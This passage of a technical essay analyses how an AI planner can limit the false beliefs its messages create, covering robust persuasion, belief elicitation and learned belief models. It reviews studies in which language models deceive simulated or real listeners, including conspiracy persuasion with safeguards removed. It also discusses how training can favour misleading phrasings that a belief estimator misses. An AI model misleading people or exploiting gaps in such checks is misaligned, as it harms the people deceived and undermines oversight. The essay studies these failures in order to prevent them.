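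so her belief rises whenever she thinks the message likelier if $\varphi$ is true. The laws of probability do not limit $r$. For any message there is a possible reader with $P(m\mid\varphi)=0.5$ and $P(m\mid\neg\varphi)=0.5/r$, who spreads the remaining probability over the other things the planner might do. Her belief after the message is

$$\frac{br}{br+1-b}$$

which approaches 1 as $r$ grows. A set of all readers contains her for every $r$ and every $m$, so every message breaks any limit smaller than $1-b$. Silence does too, because the observer notices that no message came and may have her own view of when the planner keeps quiet.

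No single reader is misled by every message the planner could send. Her probabilities for those messages add up to 1 whether $\varphi$ is true or false, so if one message is more likely when $\varphi$ is true, another must be less likely. The rule fails because it requires a single message that misleads none of the readers, and even with two readers there may be no such message.

Suppose a literal reader expects the planner to say "it works" with probability 0.6, stay silent with probability 0.35 and say "it is broken" with probability 0.05 if the program works. If the program is broken, she expects these with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A contrarian reader swaps these two sets of probabilities. The program is actually broken, and both readers initially believe it works with probability 0.5.

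| What the planner does | Literal reader's belief that the program works | Contrarian reader's belief that the program works | Larger rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "it works" | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Stays silent | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Says "it is broken" | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

Each option exceeds a limit of 0.05 under one of the two observer models. If the planner then falls back on the option whose largest rise across the two models is smallest, it will say nothing about the fault. The true statement ranks last by this measure.

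This doesn't contradict the finding that full disclosure gives a persuader the best guarantee. Hu and Weng (2018), in *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, prove that full disclosure is optimal for a sender who knows nothing about the receiver's private information. But their receivers, like those of Dworczak and Pavan, agree on what the sender's messages mean. The contrarian does not. A planner that lets the observer run the program herself may get round the disagreement, on the assumption that everyone reads a crash in the same way. (Whether some form of disclosure can serve every observer is a separate question.)

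A weak assumption about readers is enough to bring back the true statement. If every reader in the set thinks "it is broken" is at least as likely to come from a broken program as from a working one, that message cannot raise anyone's belief that the program works, and the designer does not need to know the exact probabilities. Knowing only an ordering can also help a lot in persuasion. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) considers a sender who wants a receiver to accept an offer. A sender who knows nothing about the receiver's preferences can guarantee almost nothing when there are many possible states. A sender who knows only how the receiver ranks the states can always get within $1/e$, or about 0.37, of the acceptance probability achievable with full knowledge.

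The assumption is weak, but people can violate it. For example, the onlooker who thought the robot was 75% likely to be feinting treated the robot's step towards room A as evidence for room B.

### Softer rules

The contrarian reader is possible but presumably rare, and a worst-case constraint gives her as much weight as any other observer. Three other rules give unlikely observers less weight.

A planner can limit the average rise over the set, weighting each model by its probability. Suppose the observer has $q=0.1$ with probability $w$ and otherwise $q=0.8$. The average rise from the clean log is $0.40w+0.03(1-w)$, which stays within 0.05 as long as $w$ is below about 5.5%. At $w=5\%$, the limit allows one observer in 20 to end up 90% sure of a falsehood, because the rise for the other 19 is only 0.03.

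A chance constraint instead limits the probability that the rise exceeds $\delta$. If the designer tolerates a 10% probability, the clean log passes at $w=8\%$, where the average rule would forbid it. A chance constraint ignores how far the rise exceeds $\delta$, so it would treat a rise of 0.06 for those 8% the same as a rise of 0.40. A limit on each message also doesn't determine the risk over a whole conversation. With a tolerance of 5% per message, the risk of misleading an observer at least once in 20 messages is still 5% if the same observers misread every message, but 64% if each message misleads an independently drawn 5%.

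Both rules need probabilities for the models, and those can be wrong. Babichenko and colleagues make this objection to averaging in persuasion, where it moves the need to know the receiver "one level up". For the planner, errors in the probabilities of unlikely models matter most. If the designer sets $w$ to 4% when it is really 15%, both rules allow the clean log.

Minimising regret needs no probabilities over observer models. The regret of a choice is how much worse it does for a given observer than the best choice for that observer, and the planner picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) shows how this can differ from taking the worst case. A job candidate, who is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, decides how much a recruiter will learn about her. A short contract is worth 0.1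 to her and a long one is worth 1. The recruiter is almost indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified candidate, and she does not know which one he slightly prefers.

If he leans towards short contracts, full disclosure earns her 0.05 on average, while making him 75% sure of her two times in three earns about 0.07. Under the worst-case rule, she chooses this vaguer plan. But if he leans towards long contracts, full disclosure earns 0.5 and the vaguer plan still earns 0.07. If she minimises regret instead, she chooses full disclosure, because it earns about 0.02 less in the first case but over 0.4 more in the second.

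Gradwohl and colleagues prove that such cases are exceptional. In almost all persuasion problems with finitely many states and actions, very small uncertainty about the receiver's preferences changes the sender's payoff very little under either rule. Their result doesn't cover a range as wide as 0.1 to 0.8.

A planner could minimize regret when no message passes the limit. Suppose that the full log raises a suspicious observer's false belief by 0.12 and lowers an ordinary observer's by 0.40, while a short summary raises the suspicious observer's by 0.10 and leaves the ordinary observer's unchanged. The worst-case rule selects the summary because it is better for the suspicious observer by 0.02, whereas minimizing regret selects the full log. For the literal and contrarian readers, however, minimizing regret also leads to silence. Those readers have opposite needs, so choosing which one to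 serve requires an estimate of how common each is.

### Audiences

Release notes and public reports have many readers, so the model set can describe the members of an audience as well as doubts about one person. The worst-case constraint is the same in both cases. Kosterina finds the same in persuasion, where a company's best experiment for one regulator with an unknown prior is also its best experiment for convincing every member of a large group in which all those priors occur.

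Rules softer than the worst case have different consequences when the log goes to many people. If 1% of observers have $q=0.1$, sending the clean log to one person carries a 1% risk of seriously misleading her. Sending it to 10,000 people will almost certainly mislead about 100 of them. A chance constraint with a 5% tolerance allows both. A designer who can accept the risk in the first case might still refuse to deceive a predictable group in the second, particularly if it is always the same group, such as people new to programming.

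With private messages, the planner could tell the literal reader that the program is broken and the contrarian that it works. Both would end up closer to the truth, although the planner would have told one of them a falsehood. The two might then share their messages with each other. In *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), a persuasion scheme with private signals counts as robust if it still works when each receiver sees up to $k$ signals meant for others. An honest planner that tailors its messages would need a similar test of whether it still meets the false-belief limit after such leaks.

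Readers may also differ in how much they know about past events. *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (Iyer, Xu and Zu, 2023) models a platform that sends recommendations to a stream of people, such as drivers deciding where to look for passengers, whose information about past demand is out of date to varying degrees. The paper constructs one simple rule that ignores the history, earns nearly as much as the platform could get from drivers who know no history at all, and still convinces any driver whose information is old enough. This guarantee also leaves out part of the audience, because it doesn't cover drivers with fresh information.

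### Who chooses the set

The clean log passes with one set and fails with another, so whoever chooses the set largely decides what the planner may say. The planner should not choose it, because a narrower set permits messages that earn more reward, and training for reward would therefore favour a planner that treats credulous readers as implausible. A company that earns money when people approve the planner's work has a similar incentive. A wide set protects the observers, but its mistaken bans also harm them when they get forty pages instead of a useful summary.

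Data can replace some of the judgement, as in Rosenthal's example. A designer can also fit a set of observer models to people's answers so that it includes the true observer's model with a chosen probability. In both cases, the people who supplied the data have to resemble the people who will read the messages.

An auditor could also check whether the planner applies its set of observer models consistently. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in a preliminary draft of *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, state conditions on choices under which a sender behaves as if it were guarding against the worst leak of extra information from a set of possible leaks. One condition is that this set must not depend on the options open to the receiver. A planner that met the equivalent condition would guard against the same readers whether the observer was deciding on a large purchase or was only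 curious. The auditor could test this by keeping the log the same and changing what is at stake.

Kitano and Yanagita also assume that a sender who reveals nothing faces no risk, because the receiver has no signal to check. They acknowledge that this may not fit their own motivating examples. The assumption is less suitable for a planner, because it would not fit an observer who takes silence to mean that the installation succeeded.

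No set can include everyone, so its author has to choose which readers the planner may ignore. Leaving out the contrarian does little harm if hardly anyone reads that way. But the set from 0.75 to 0.9 leaves out people who expect faults to show up in logs, so it does not protect the readers whom a clean log misleads.

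## Asking observers what they believe

Even a wide set of observer models is a guess about how people interpret what they see. Asking the observer what she believes replaces part of that guess with a measurement. Economists and psychologists call this belief elicitation, and they often offer payments designed to reward truthful answers most.

### Making the true belief pay best

Suppose the observer has read the clean log and gives the program a probability $b$ of working. A designer asks her for this probability, and she reports $x$. The quadratic scoring rule pays her 1 minus the squared error of her report, where the truth counts as 1 if the program works and 0 if it does not. Her expected payment and its slope are

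$$E(x)=b\,[1-(1-x)^2]+(1-b)\,[1-x^2]$$

$$E'(x)=2b(1-x)-2(1-b)x=2(b-x)$$

The slope is positive below $b$ and negative above it, so she earns most on average by reporting $x=b$. Any other report lowers her average earnings by $(x-b)^2$. This penalty is small for moderate errors. For example, someone who believes 0.80 and reports 0.70 loses only 0.01 on average.

The derivation assumes that she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average payment. Suppose instead that she values money at its square root, so that each extra cent is worth less to her than the one before. If her belief is 0.80, her best report is then about 0.74. Compared with reporting 0.80, this raises her payment from 0.36 to 0.45 if the program is broken, and lowers it only from 0.96 to 0.93 if the program works.

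This error is dangerous for a planner with a false-belief limit of 0.05 because it can hide a violation. If the same person's belief rises from 0.50 to 0.567, she reports a rise to 0.55, which appears to be within the limit. If it rises to 0.90, she reports 0.83.

### Paying in chances of a prize

The usual fix is to let the observer's report determine her chance of winning a fixed prize. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) introduced a method of this kind. In its common form, a report of $x$ wins the prize with probability $1-(1-x)^2$ if the event happens and $1-x^2$ if it does not. Because she either wins the prize or gets nothing, it no longer matters how quickly the value she places on extra money diminishes. She wants the highest overall chance of winning, and the derivation above shows that reporting her true belief gives it.

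This still assumes that she combines her own probability with the stated chances by multiplying and adding. Healy's lecture notes *ExpEcon Methods* (updated 2026) describe the experimental evidence for that assumption as mostly negative, with scoring rules as an exception.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people answer truthfully under the rule. Such a test requires knowing the true belief, so they supplied it. They told 60 students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, for example eight in ten, then asked how likely the red urn was. The right answer was to repeat the number. Over ten rounds, with the winning chances for each possible report shown on the screen, 41.5% of reports were wrong. When the stated chance was not 50%, 52.8% were wrong, and more of these errors were towards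 50% than towards the nearer extreme.

Another group saw none of the numbers and learned only that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. Of their reports, 21.7% were wrong, with no bias towards the middle. A further group started without the numbers but saw after each round what they had earned. Their error rate rose from the same 21.7% to 34.2% by the last two rounds.

People drift toward 50% because doing so improves their odds in the unlikely case and barely lowers them overall. At a belief of 0.80, reporting 0.70 instead of 0.80 lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but raises the chance of winning on the unlikely blue urn from 36% to 51%. One participant explained that answering 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize either way. Danz and colleagues then dropped the question about beliefs and offered 162 people only the pairs of lotteries. Most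 of them failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance, so confusion about the question cannot be the whole explanation.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias, but it reuses the original data, so it checks the analysis without testing whether other people behave the same way. Healy and Kagel ran new experiments in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* and got a different result. When the right answer was 60%, 96.6% of individuals under the lottery-chance rule gave it. Healy and Kagel also had pairs of people agree on answers in a chat window, then checked the chats for signs of manipulation. Under the same rule, 8 of 61 pairs departed from a belief they had stated.

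Healy and Kagel then tried a payment rule that rewards lying. Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event is more than 50% likely can expect to earn the most by reporting 100%. On the same question, 89.8% of individuals still answered truthfully. This suggests that many people report honestly out of habit or a dislike of lying, and that a low error rate is poor evidence that a payment rule works. Healy and Kagel think their results differ from those of Danz and colleagues partly because the earlier study used a slider that made exact answers harder to enter.

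One recommended method is a price list. Each of its 100 rows offers a choice between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it with a stated chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. A person who believes the event has a probability of 0.80 should bet on the event up to row 80 and take the stated chance after that. Only one randomly chosen row counts, so if she switches at a different row, she risks getting the option she likes less. She does not need to multiply anything.

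Paying for accurate answers may not be worth the trouble online. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the lottery-chance rule took participants more time and effort and led to larger errors than asking without payment. An earlier comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon), found no difference in average accuracy.

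A designer can probably get usable answers by asking a plain question, perhaps adding, truthfully, that accurate answers pay the most. But a single answer is too rough to check a limit of 0.05, because the false reports that Danz and colleagues recorded were off by about 0.17 on average.

Paying observers for accuracy also requires someone to check whether the program works. There are methods for questions that nobody can check, but they are so complicated that researchers tend to tell participants only that honesty maximises their reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this the "intimidation method" and cites a study in which the assurance was false. A planner that must not deceive observers could not give them such a false assurance.

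### Why choices do not reveal beliefs

Watching what people do can't fully replace asking them what they believe, because actions also depend on what people want. A manager who approves a program gains $g$ if it works and loses $l$ if it does not, so she should approve whenever her confidence that it will work exceeds $l/(g+l)$. One manager could lose five times what she could gain, so her threshold is 83%, and she approves because she is 90% sure. Another could lose only a quarter of what she could gain, so her threshold is 20%, and she approves at 30%. A designer who sees only the approvals can't tell which manager is more confident.

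Rejections are also hard to interpret. If the careful manager rejects a broken program, the planner may conclude that the clean log did not fool her, even though it raised her belief that the program works from 50% to 80%. Lang and colleagues found the same ambiguity in learning from human feedback, and here it affects inferences about the observer's beliefs.

Changing the stakes and watching when she switches would separate the two, and a price list does this on a small scale. A scoring rule also offers her a choice between bets, with a prize fixed by the designer. But the prize has to be worth the same to her whether or not the event happens, and *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that even the lottery-chance rule depends on this. Suppose the manager will lose her bonus if the program fails, which makes the prize worth twice as much to her in that case. If $b$ is her belief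 that the program will succeed, her best report is $b/(b+2(1-b))$, which is 0.67 for a belief of 0.80.

Paying people to report their beliefs can also change what they do. Suppose a manager picks one of two programs and then earns a quadratic payment for saying how likely her pick is to work. She thinks program A has a 60% chance and program B a 10% chance. Truthful reports pay 0.76 on average for A and 0.91 for B, because she is surer about B. If the payment is large enough, she picks B, the program she expects to fail. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, identify the questions for which a designer can reward truthful reports without changing the original choice.

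Danz and colleagues show how inaccurate reports of beliefs can distort conclusions about preferences. They repeated a well-known experiment in which men choose to compete in a tournament more often than women who perform equally well. The women might doubt that they will win, or they might dislike competing. Among 74 students who reported their beliefs without seeing the payment numbers, women gave themselves a 15-point lower chance of coming first, and allowing for this cut the gap in entry from 26 to 15 points. Among 68 students who saw the numbers, the gap in reported confidence was only 4 points, and allowing for it explained none of the gap in entry. The samples are small, but a researcher with only the second group's data would have attributed the whole gap in entry to preferences about competing.

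### What an answer settles

An honest answer replaces the model's value for $b_M(\varphi)$, the observer's belief before the planner acts. It also stops errors from adding up over a conversation. The observer who received 20 clean logs would have said 0.55 after the first and 0.73 after the fifth, while the planner still predicted 0.50.

Asking an observer what she believes now doesn't reveal what she will believe after the AI acts. Two observers who both report a belief of 0.50 today can react very differently to a clean log tomorrow, so a rule that checks an action beforehand still has to predict the observer's reaction. Of the kinds of ignorance described at the start, asking solves the problem of an unobserved belief, but it only narrows an uncertain parameter and may never expose a misspecified model.

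Her answers before and after reading a log give some information about how she reads. If the clean log takes her from 0.50 to 0.90, her odds have risen ninefold, which implies $q=0.1$. If she believes 0.90 but reports 0.83, the same calculation gives 0.18. The estimate helps with the next short log but is of little use for a forty-page one.

The designer could ask the observer in advance how sure she would be if she saw a clean log. She would have to predict her own reaction, and she would learn from the question that a clean log can hide a fault.

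### Beliefs before and after talking with an AI

Several recent experiments, most of them about persuasion or correction, record what people believe before and after a conversation with a language model. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the four most relevant to deception, which involved 3,996 Americans. Participants each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

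| Model | Participants | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

The last row shows that belief in a theory can rise even when an AI makes fewer false claims. The instruction cut the share of plainly false claims in arguments for a theory from 22.8% to 5.9%, yet belief still rose. The cause may be the remaining false claims or true statements chosen to mislead. The average rise would fall just within a limit of 0.05, but averages can hide much larger changes in individuals. In the first experiment, 7% of those who heard the case for a theory moved at least 40 points towards it.

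Costello and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the AI. Participants it had argued into a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative than did those it had argued out of one, and they rated it as no more biased. Their trust in AI also rose more. A designer who checks for deception by asking whether users trust the assistant would therefore be most reassured by the users it had misled, so the designer has to ask what users believe about the statement itself.

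These experiments had no control group that talked about an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues relied on earlier work in which such groups' beliefs barely changed. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) does include one. In its second study, 903 people rated a conspiracy theory they already believed. A conversation in which GPT-5.2 argued against the theory lowered belief from 80.5 to 65.9, while an unrelated chat, for example about cats and dogs, lowered it by 1.4 points. In the first study, with 1,290 people, the effect was about the same when the researchers told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, and about a third as large when they told it to persuade without facts or reasoning.

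*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly gives some participants a general warning before a model tries to change their minds, and compares their beliefs before and after. A similar experiment would show whether a warning made the onlookers in the path-planning studies misread honest movement, though the model in this paper really is trying to persuade people.

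None of this measures how inaccurate a planner's predictions are. Measuring that would require a model to write down, before each message, what it expects the person to believe, so that a researcher could compare the prediction with her answer.

### Acting, asking and correcting

A planner does not have to predict an observer's beliefs perfectly if it can ask about them afterwards. It can send a message, ask what she now believes, and compare her answer with the facts. If her belief in something false has risen by more than $\delta$ since the start of the conversation, the planner explains the error and asks again. The limit then applies to her beliefs after these corrections.

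The conspiracy experiments ended with a correction of this kind. After people had heard the case for a theory, the researchers told them that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and then to 10%. Corrections can work, at least within a single session and when they admit the deception. A planner that misled people by accident would have to discover this before it could correct them.

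Asking observers what they believe doesn't help if they act before they are asked. The warehouse worker who reads 125 kg may have hung 120 kg from the hoist by then, and a correction would come too late to help. A planner can avoid this by asking her, after she reads the message, to state what load she thinks is safe before the hoist will lift. This takes her a few seconds each time, which is reasonable for a hoist but would be annoying in a text editor.

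The choice of method can therefore depend on the stakes. A manager who merges a faulty program can usually undo it the next morning, so it is enough to ask what the manager believes and correct any mistakes. If the program sends payments, or a report goes to 10,000 readers whom nobody can question, the planner needs a rule that checks the message before it is sent, such as the worst-case constraint.

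### Objections to asking

Asking observers what they believe may change their beliefs. Someone who had not thought about whether the tests cover the payment code will think about it once asked. In *Just the Facts*, the control group described a belief, rated it, and rated it again after an unrelated chat, and the ratings hardly changed. The researchers also varied whether people first rated the belief before or after explaining their evidence for it, and found no detectable difference in the starting ratings or in the effect of the conversation. However, the test could have missed a difference of less than about six points, and these were firm beliefs that people had held for some time. A belief formed a minute ago from a log is probably easier to change.

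*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics, collects the first ratings before its other preliminary questions, so that the ratings are less salient when the conversation begins. A designer can also mix in questions unrelated to the fault. A hint towards the truth does no harm unless a suspicious reader takes it the wrong way. A planner that chooses its own questions could use them to mislead, so its questions should have to respect the same limit as any other message.

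People also have no settled belief about many things. If a user has never considered whether a program handles leap years, her answer of 50% may only mean that she does not know. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) addresses this by asking people for a belief and then for their confidence that it lies within three percentage points of the correct one, with payments that give them no reason to distort the first answer. The planner could then treat a vague answer as a range. If the user's belief was between 0.45 and 0.55 before a message and between 0.50 and 0.60 after it, the rise could be as large as 0.15. A planner that guards against the largest rise would have to send a correction that she may not need, which seems acceptable.

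The designer cannot ask about every false belief, because a single report on a program supports hundreds of conclusions and false beliefs spread to subjects that never came up. In the first of the conspiracy experiments, hearing the case for one theory also raised belief in others. The designer can ask about the few statements that the observer's decision depends on and pick some of the rest at random. With 200 statements and five random questions, the chance of asking about a particular false belief is 2.5% per conversation. If 100 people share that belief, the chance that at least one of them is asked about it is 92%. Random questions protect later readers more than the first ones, and only if the planner cannot predict the questions. Otherwise, training for reward would favour misleading people about whatever the questions leave out.

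Observers may misreport their beliefs for their own benefit. A customer may claim to be doubtful to get a longer explanation or a discount, and a reviewer who approved a program that later crashed has a reason to say that she never trusted it. The pairs in Healy and Kagel's chats were mostly honest even when they could earn more by lying, but at most $8 was at stake and no one was going to blame them. Asking before the outcome is known helps, as does keeping the answers from whoever judges the reviewer. It also helps if someone other than the planner asks, because a planner that is judged on the beliefs she reports can gain by influencing her answer instead of her belief.

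## Learning a belief model from data

A designer who can't ask every observer in time can collect answers from some of them and fit a model that predicts what the others will believe. The designer can instead use a language model, which has learned from a great deal of human writing, in place of the observer. Either way, the planner gets a learned belief model, which supplies the two beliefs that the false-belief limit compares. The limit protects people only to the extent that the model predicts their beliefs correctly.

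### A language model in the listener's place

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had one language model play a speaker with a goal and another play a listener who was not told to be suspicious. A third model read their conversation and reported what the listener believed about a short list of facts.

The experiments used four tasks. A seller tries to get a buyer to view a small, noisy house with a garage and a basement but no backyard. A nutritionist advises a patient who may resist changing habits. A charity worker asks for part of a $2 bonus on behalf of a charity that spends only 65% of donations on children, while its competitors spend over 80%. In the last task, two players divide books, hats and balls, which they value differently.

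The measure they propose is belief misalignment. Let $x$ list the facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Let $\hat b_0$ be the listener's estimated beliefs before the speaker's first message and $\hat b_n$ her estimated beliefs after its $n$th and last. Then

$$\text{misalignment}=\frac1n\Big(\lVert x-\hat b_n\rVert_1-\lVert x-\hat b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

The double bars add up the gaps between belief and truth over all the facts. A positive score means the listener ended further from the truth than she began. The regret measure does not show whether she moved toward the truth or away from it.

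Suppose the buyer starts at 0.5 on all five facts about the house, a total gap of 2.5. The seller truthfully mentions the garage and the basement and falsely calls the house big, and the buyer comes to believe each claim with probability 0.9. The gap is now $0.1+0.1+0.9+0.5+0.5=2.1$, a drop of 0.4, so over four messages the seller scores −0.1. By this measure the seller informed her, even though her false belief that the house is big rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The false-belief limit would forbid this, because it applies to each false statement separately. Because the score is divided by the number of messages, a seller can also halve a bad score by adding as many empty remarks as it has already made.

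### How often the models misled the simulated listener

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 or earlier without telling them to deceive. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a score is not a change in probability.

| Model | House | Nutrition | Charity | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
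| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline result is that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns even with harmless instructions. This number matches the four-task average of a simpler measure, which is the share of the speaker's messages that a language-model judge labels deceptive, not the rate of false beliefs.

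The paper reports an average deception rate of 43% for models trained with human feedback. In the table above, the six models with such training or similar tuning average 0.41, and the two base models average 0.43. Although these averages are close, tuning shifted some scores a lot in both directions. It cut the smaller Llama's score on nutrition from 0.44 to 0.13, and raised the larger Llama's score in the house scenario, where a sale depends on the buyer's false impressions, from 0.20 to 0.67. Telling models to deceive raised deceptiveness by up to 31% above their usual level.

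To check the measure, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment correlated with these ratings at 0.788, more strongly than regret (0.738), the share of deceptive messages (0.672), the share of false messages (0.609) and a language model's rating of deceptiveness (0.584). If the 60 dialogues are independent, the 95% interval for belief misalignment's correlation is about 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over regret may be due to chance.

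The ratings measure how deceptive a conversation looks to an outsider, not what a person in the buyer's position would have come to believe. A rater can give a clumsy lie the top score even if it would fool nobody. A correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimated changes in belief are the right size. If the language model reported only half of every change in belief that a person would undergo, the correlation would stay at 0.788, and a planner with a limit of 0.05 could raise a person's false belief by 0.10.

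### Training against the simulated listener

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the smaller Llama model as the house seller, on about 9,700 dialogue pairs. They used reinforcement learning over whole conversations, because a false impression can build up across messages that each look harmless. The best version was rewarded only for low belief misalignment. It scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, a 77.6% reduction.

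The paper describes the loss in task performance as small, but the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Ordinary fine-tuning on filtered dialogues reached 0.25 and kept the reward at 0.52. Instructions did not reliably help. A 70-billion-parameter Llama told to be truthful scored 0.75, worse than any of the eight models without that instruction.

In this experiment the same language model estimated beliefs for both training and evaluation. A lower score could therefore mean that the seller had become more honest, or that it had found phrasings whose effect on people the language model understates. Selection against an imperfect observer model tends to find such phrasings. The listener was built to take statements at face value, so the seller probably had to drop most of its outright lies, but it could still mislead with true statements. In the paper's example, a seller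 truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms and the buyer infers that it has many bedrooms. Abdulhai and colleagues left such links between facts out of their tasks. People's beliefs contain them, so a seller could learn to exploit a link that the simulated listener doesn't make.

A simple experiment could tell the two explanations apart. People could play the buyer against the trained seller and the original one, then report their beliefs about the five facts.

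### Estimated beliefs as a condition on what to say

Estimated beliefs can be used in a reward penalty. *BEDA* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses them in a condition that a message must meet before the agent may send it, which is closer to the form of the false-belief limit.

Their system has a fixed list of events, such as "the friend opened the plastic box three hours ago". A small trained network (BERT, a language model that predates ChatGPT) estimates two probabilities for each event: that it is true, and that the listener knows it. Writing $K_BE$ for "listener B knows event E", the speaker may use an event adversarially only if

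$$P_A(E)\ge 1-\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad P_A(\neg K_BE)\ge 1-\epsilon$$

The speaker must be nearly sure that the event is true and nearly sure that the listener doesn't know it. For cooperation, the second condition becomes $P_A(K_BE)\ge1-\epsilon$, so the speaker stays on common ground. A large language model, which Li and colleagues left unchanged, then turns a permitted event into a sentence.

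They tested the system on three games between language models. In the first, a keeper tries to make a burglar open the wrong container. The system raised the keeper's success rate on all seven underlying models, with gains from 5.0 points (46.6% to 51.6%) to 20.6 points (52.7% to 73.3%). With random beliefs in place of estimated ones, the model that gained the most reached only 59.3%.

In the second game, two players compare lists to find a friend they have in common. GPT-4 succeeded 75.0% of the time on its own, 75.1% with random beliefs, 76.0% with an earlier method that puts all the estimated beliefs into the prompt, and 82.5% with the condition. The estimated beliefs helped little unless the condition selected which ones the model should act on. One small model did slightly worse with the condition (31.9% against 33.3%). In the third game, a negotiation over camping supplies, GPT-3.5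 and GPT-4 reached better deals with the system than with any of the alternatives.

The estimator was correct about 89% of the time in the burglar game, 90% in the friends game and 74% in the negotiation. This accuracy is respectable for choosing a topic but low for limiting deception, because a planner that makes 20 independent checks at 90% accuracy gets at least one wrong 88% of the time.

Li and colleagues estimate what the listener knows now, but an honest planner needs to predict what she will believe after the next message. A condition on events also does not control the sentence the language model writes. In one of the paper's examples, the keeper assures the burglar that the decoy container has been untouched for a while, although the burglar's friend opened it three hours earlier.

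### Beliefs as lists of features

Both of these systems need someone to list the facts in advance. The earlier work by Lang and colleagues on human feedback needed even more: a probability for everything that might have happened in a run. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré treat this as unrealistic in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that a person thinks in terms of a limited number of features and believes each one is present to some degree.

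Their aim is to learn what an evaluator values from feedback she gives under false beliefs. Each run $\vec s$ has true feature strengths $\lambda_\omega(\vec s)$, one for each feature $\omega$. When the evaluator sees an observation $o$, she believes the strengths to be $e_\omega(o)$. If she values each feature at $r_\omega$, the real worth of a run and the score she gives are

$$G(\vec s)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\vec s)\,r_\omega\qquad\qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_\omega e_\omega(o)\,r_\omega$$

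The values $r_\omega$ appear in both equations, so a system given $\lambda$ and $e$ can solve the right-hand equation for $r_\omega$ and substitute the result into the left-hand one.

Suppose an evaluator values a working block of code at 2 and a security hole at −5. She misses the hole in one working block, so she scores it 2. If she misses the hole in every block that has one, her scores are the same whether she values holes at −5 or +5, and the system may learn to reward holes. Now add a working block in which she notices a hole. She scores it −3, so the system infers that she values a hole at −5. It can then correct her score for the first block from 2 to −3, even though she never found out about that hole.

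Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when feedback determines the worth of every run in this way, leaving none of the ambiguity described earlier. A model is complete if the true strengths of every run are a weighted sum of strengths that the evaluator has believed on some occasion. She may often be wrong, but she must sometimes notice each kind of fault that can occur. Prior knowledge can fill a gap, as in another of their examples, where a system learns what stories a child likes without ever showing her a scary one, because it already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

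### Covering instead of matching

Nobody has a list of the features an evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré require only a belief model that covers the true one. One belief model covers another if, for every set of values the second allows, the first allows a set that gives the same worth to every run and the same score to every observation.

They illustrate this with a robot hand on a grid of four cells, one of which holds a button. The evaluator watches from below, so she can't tell how far up the grid anything is. She also doesn't care about orientation, so she distinguishes only three arrangements: hand over the button, next to it, or diagonal to it. The designer's model distinguishes all 16 arrangements of hand and button, and gives equal value to those that differ only by a rotation or reflection. This model gets her features wrong, but it is complete and still covers her model.

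If the designer drops the rule about equal values, the model still covers hers, but it is no longer complete. It allows a reward of +1 for a press in one arrangement and −1 for a press in its mirror image. The two arrangements look the same from below, so no feedback can rule this out. Lang and Forré prove in general that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. The designer faces a similar trade-off when choosing how wide to make a set of observer models.

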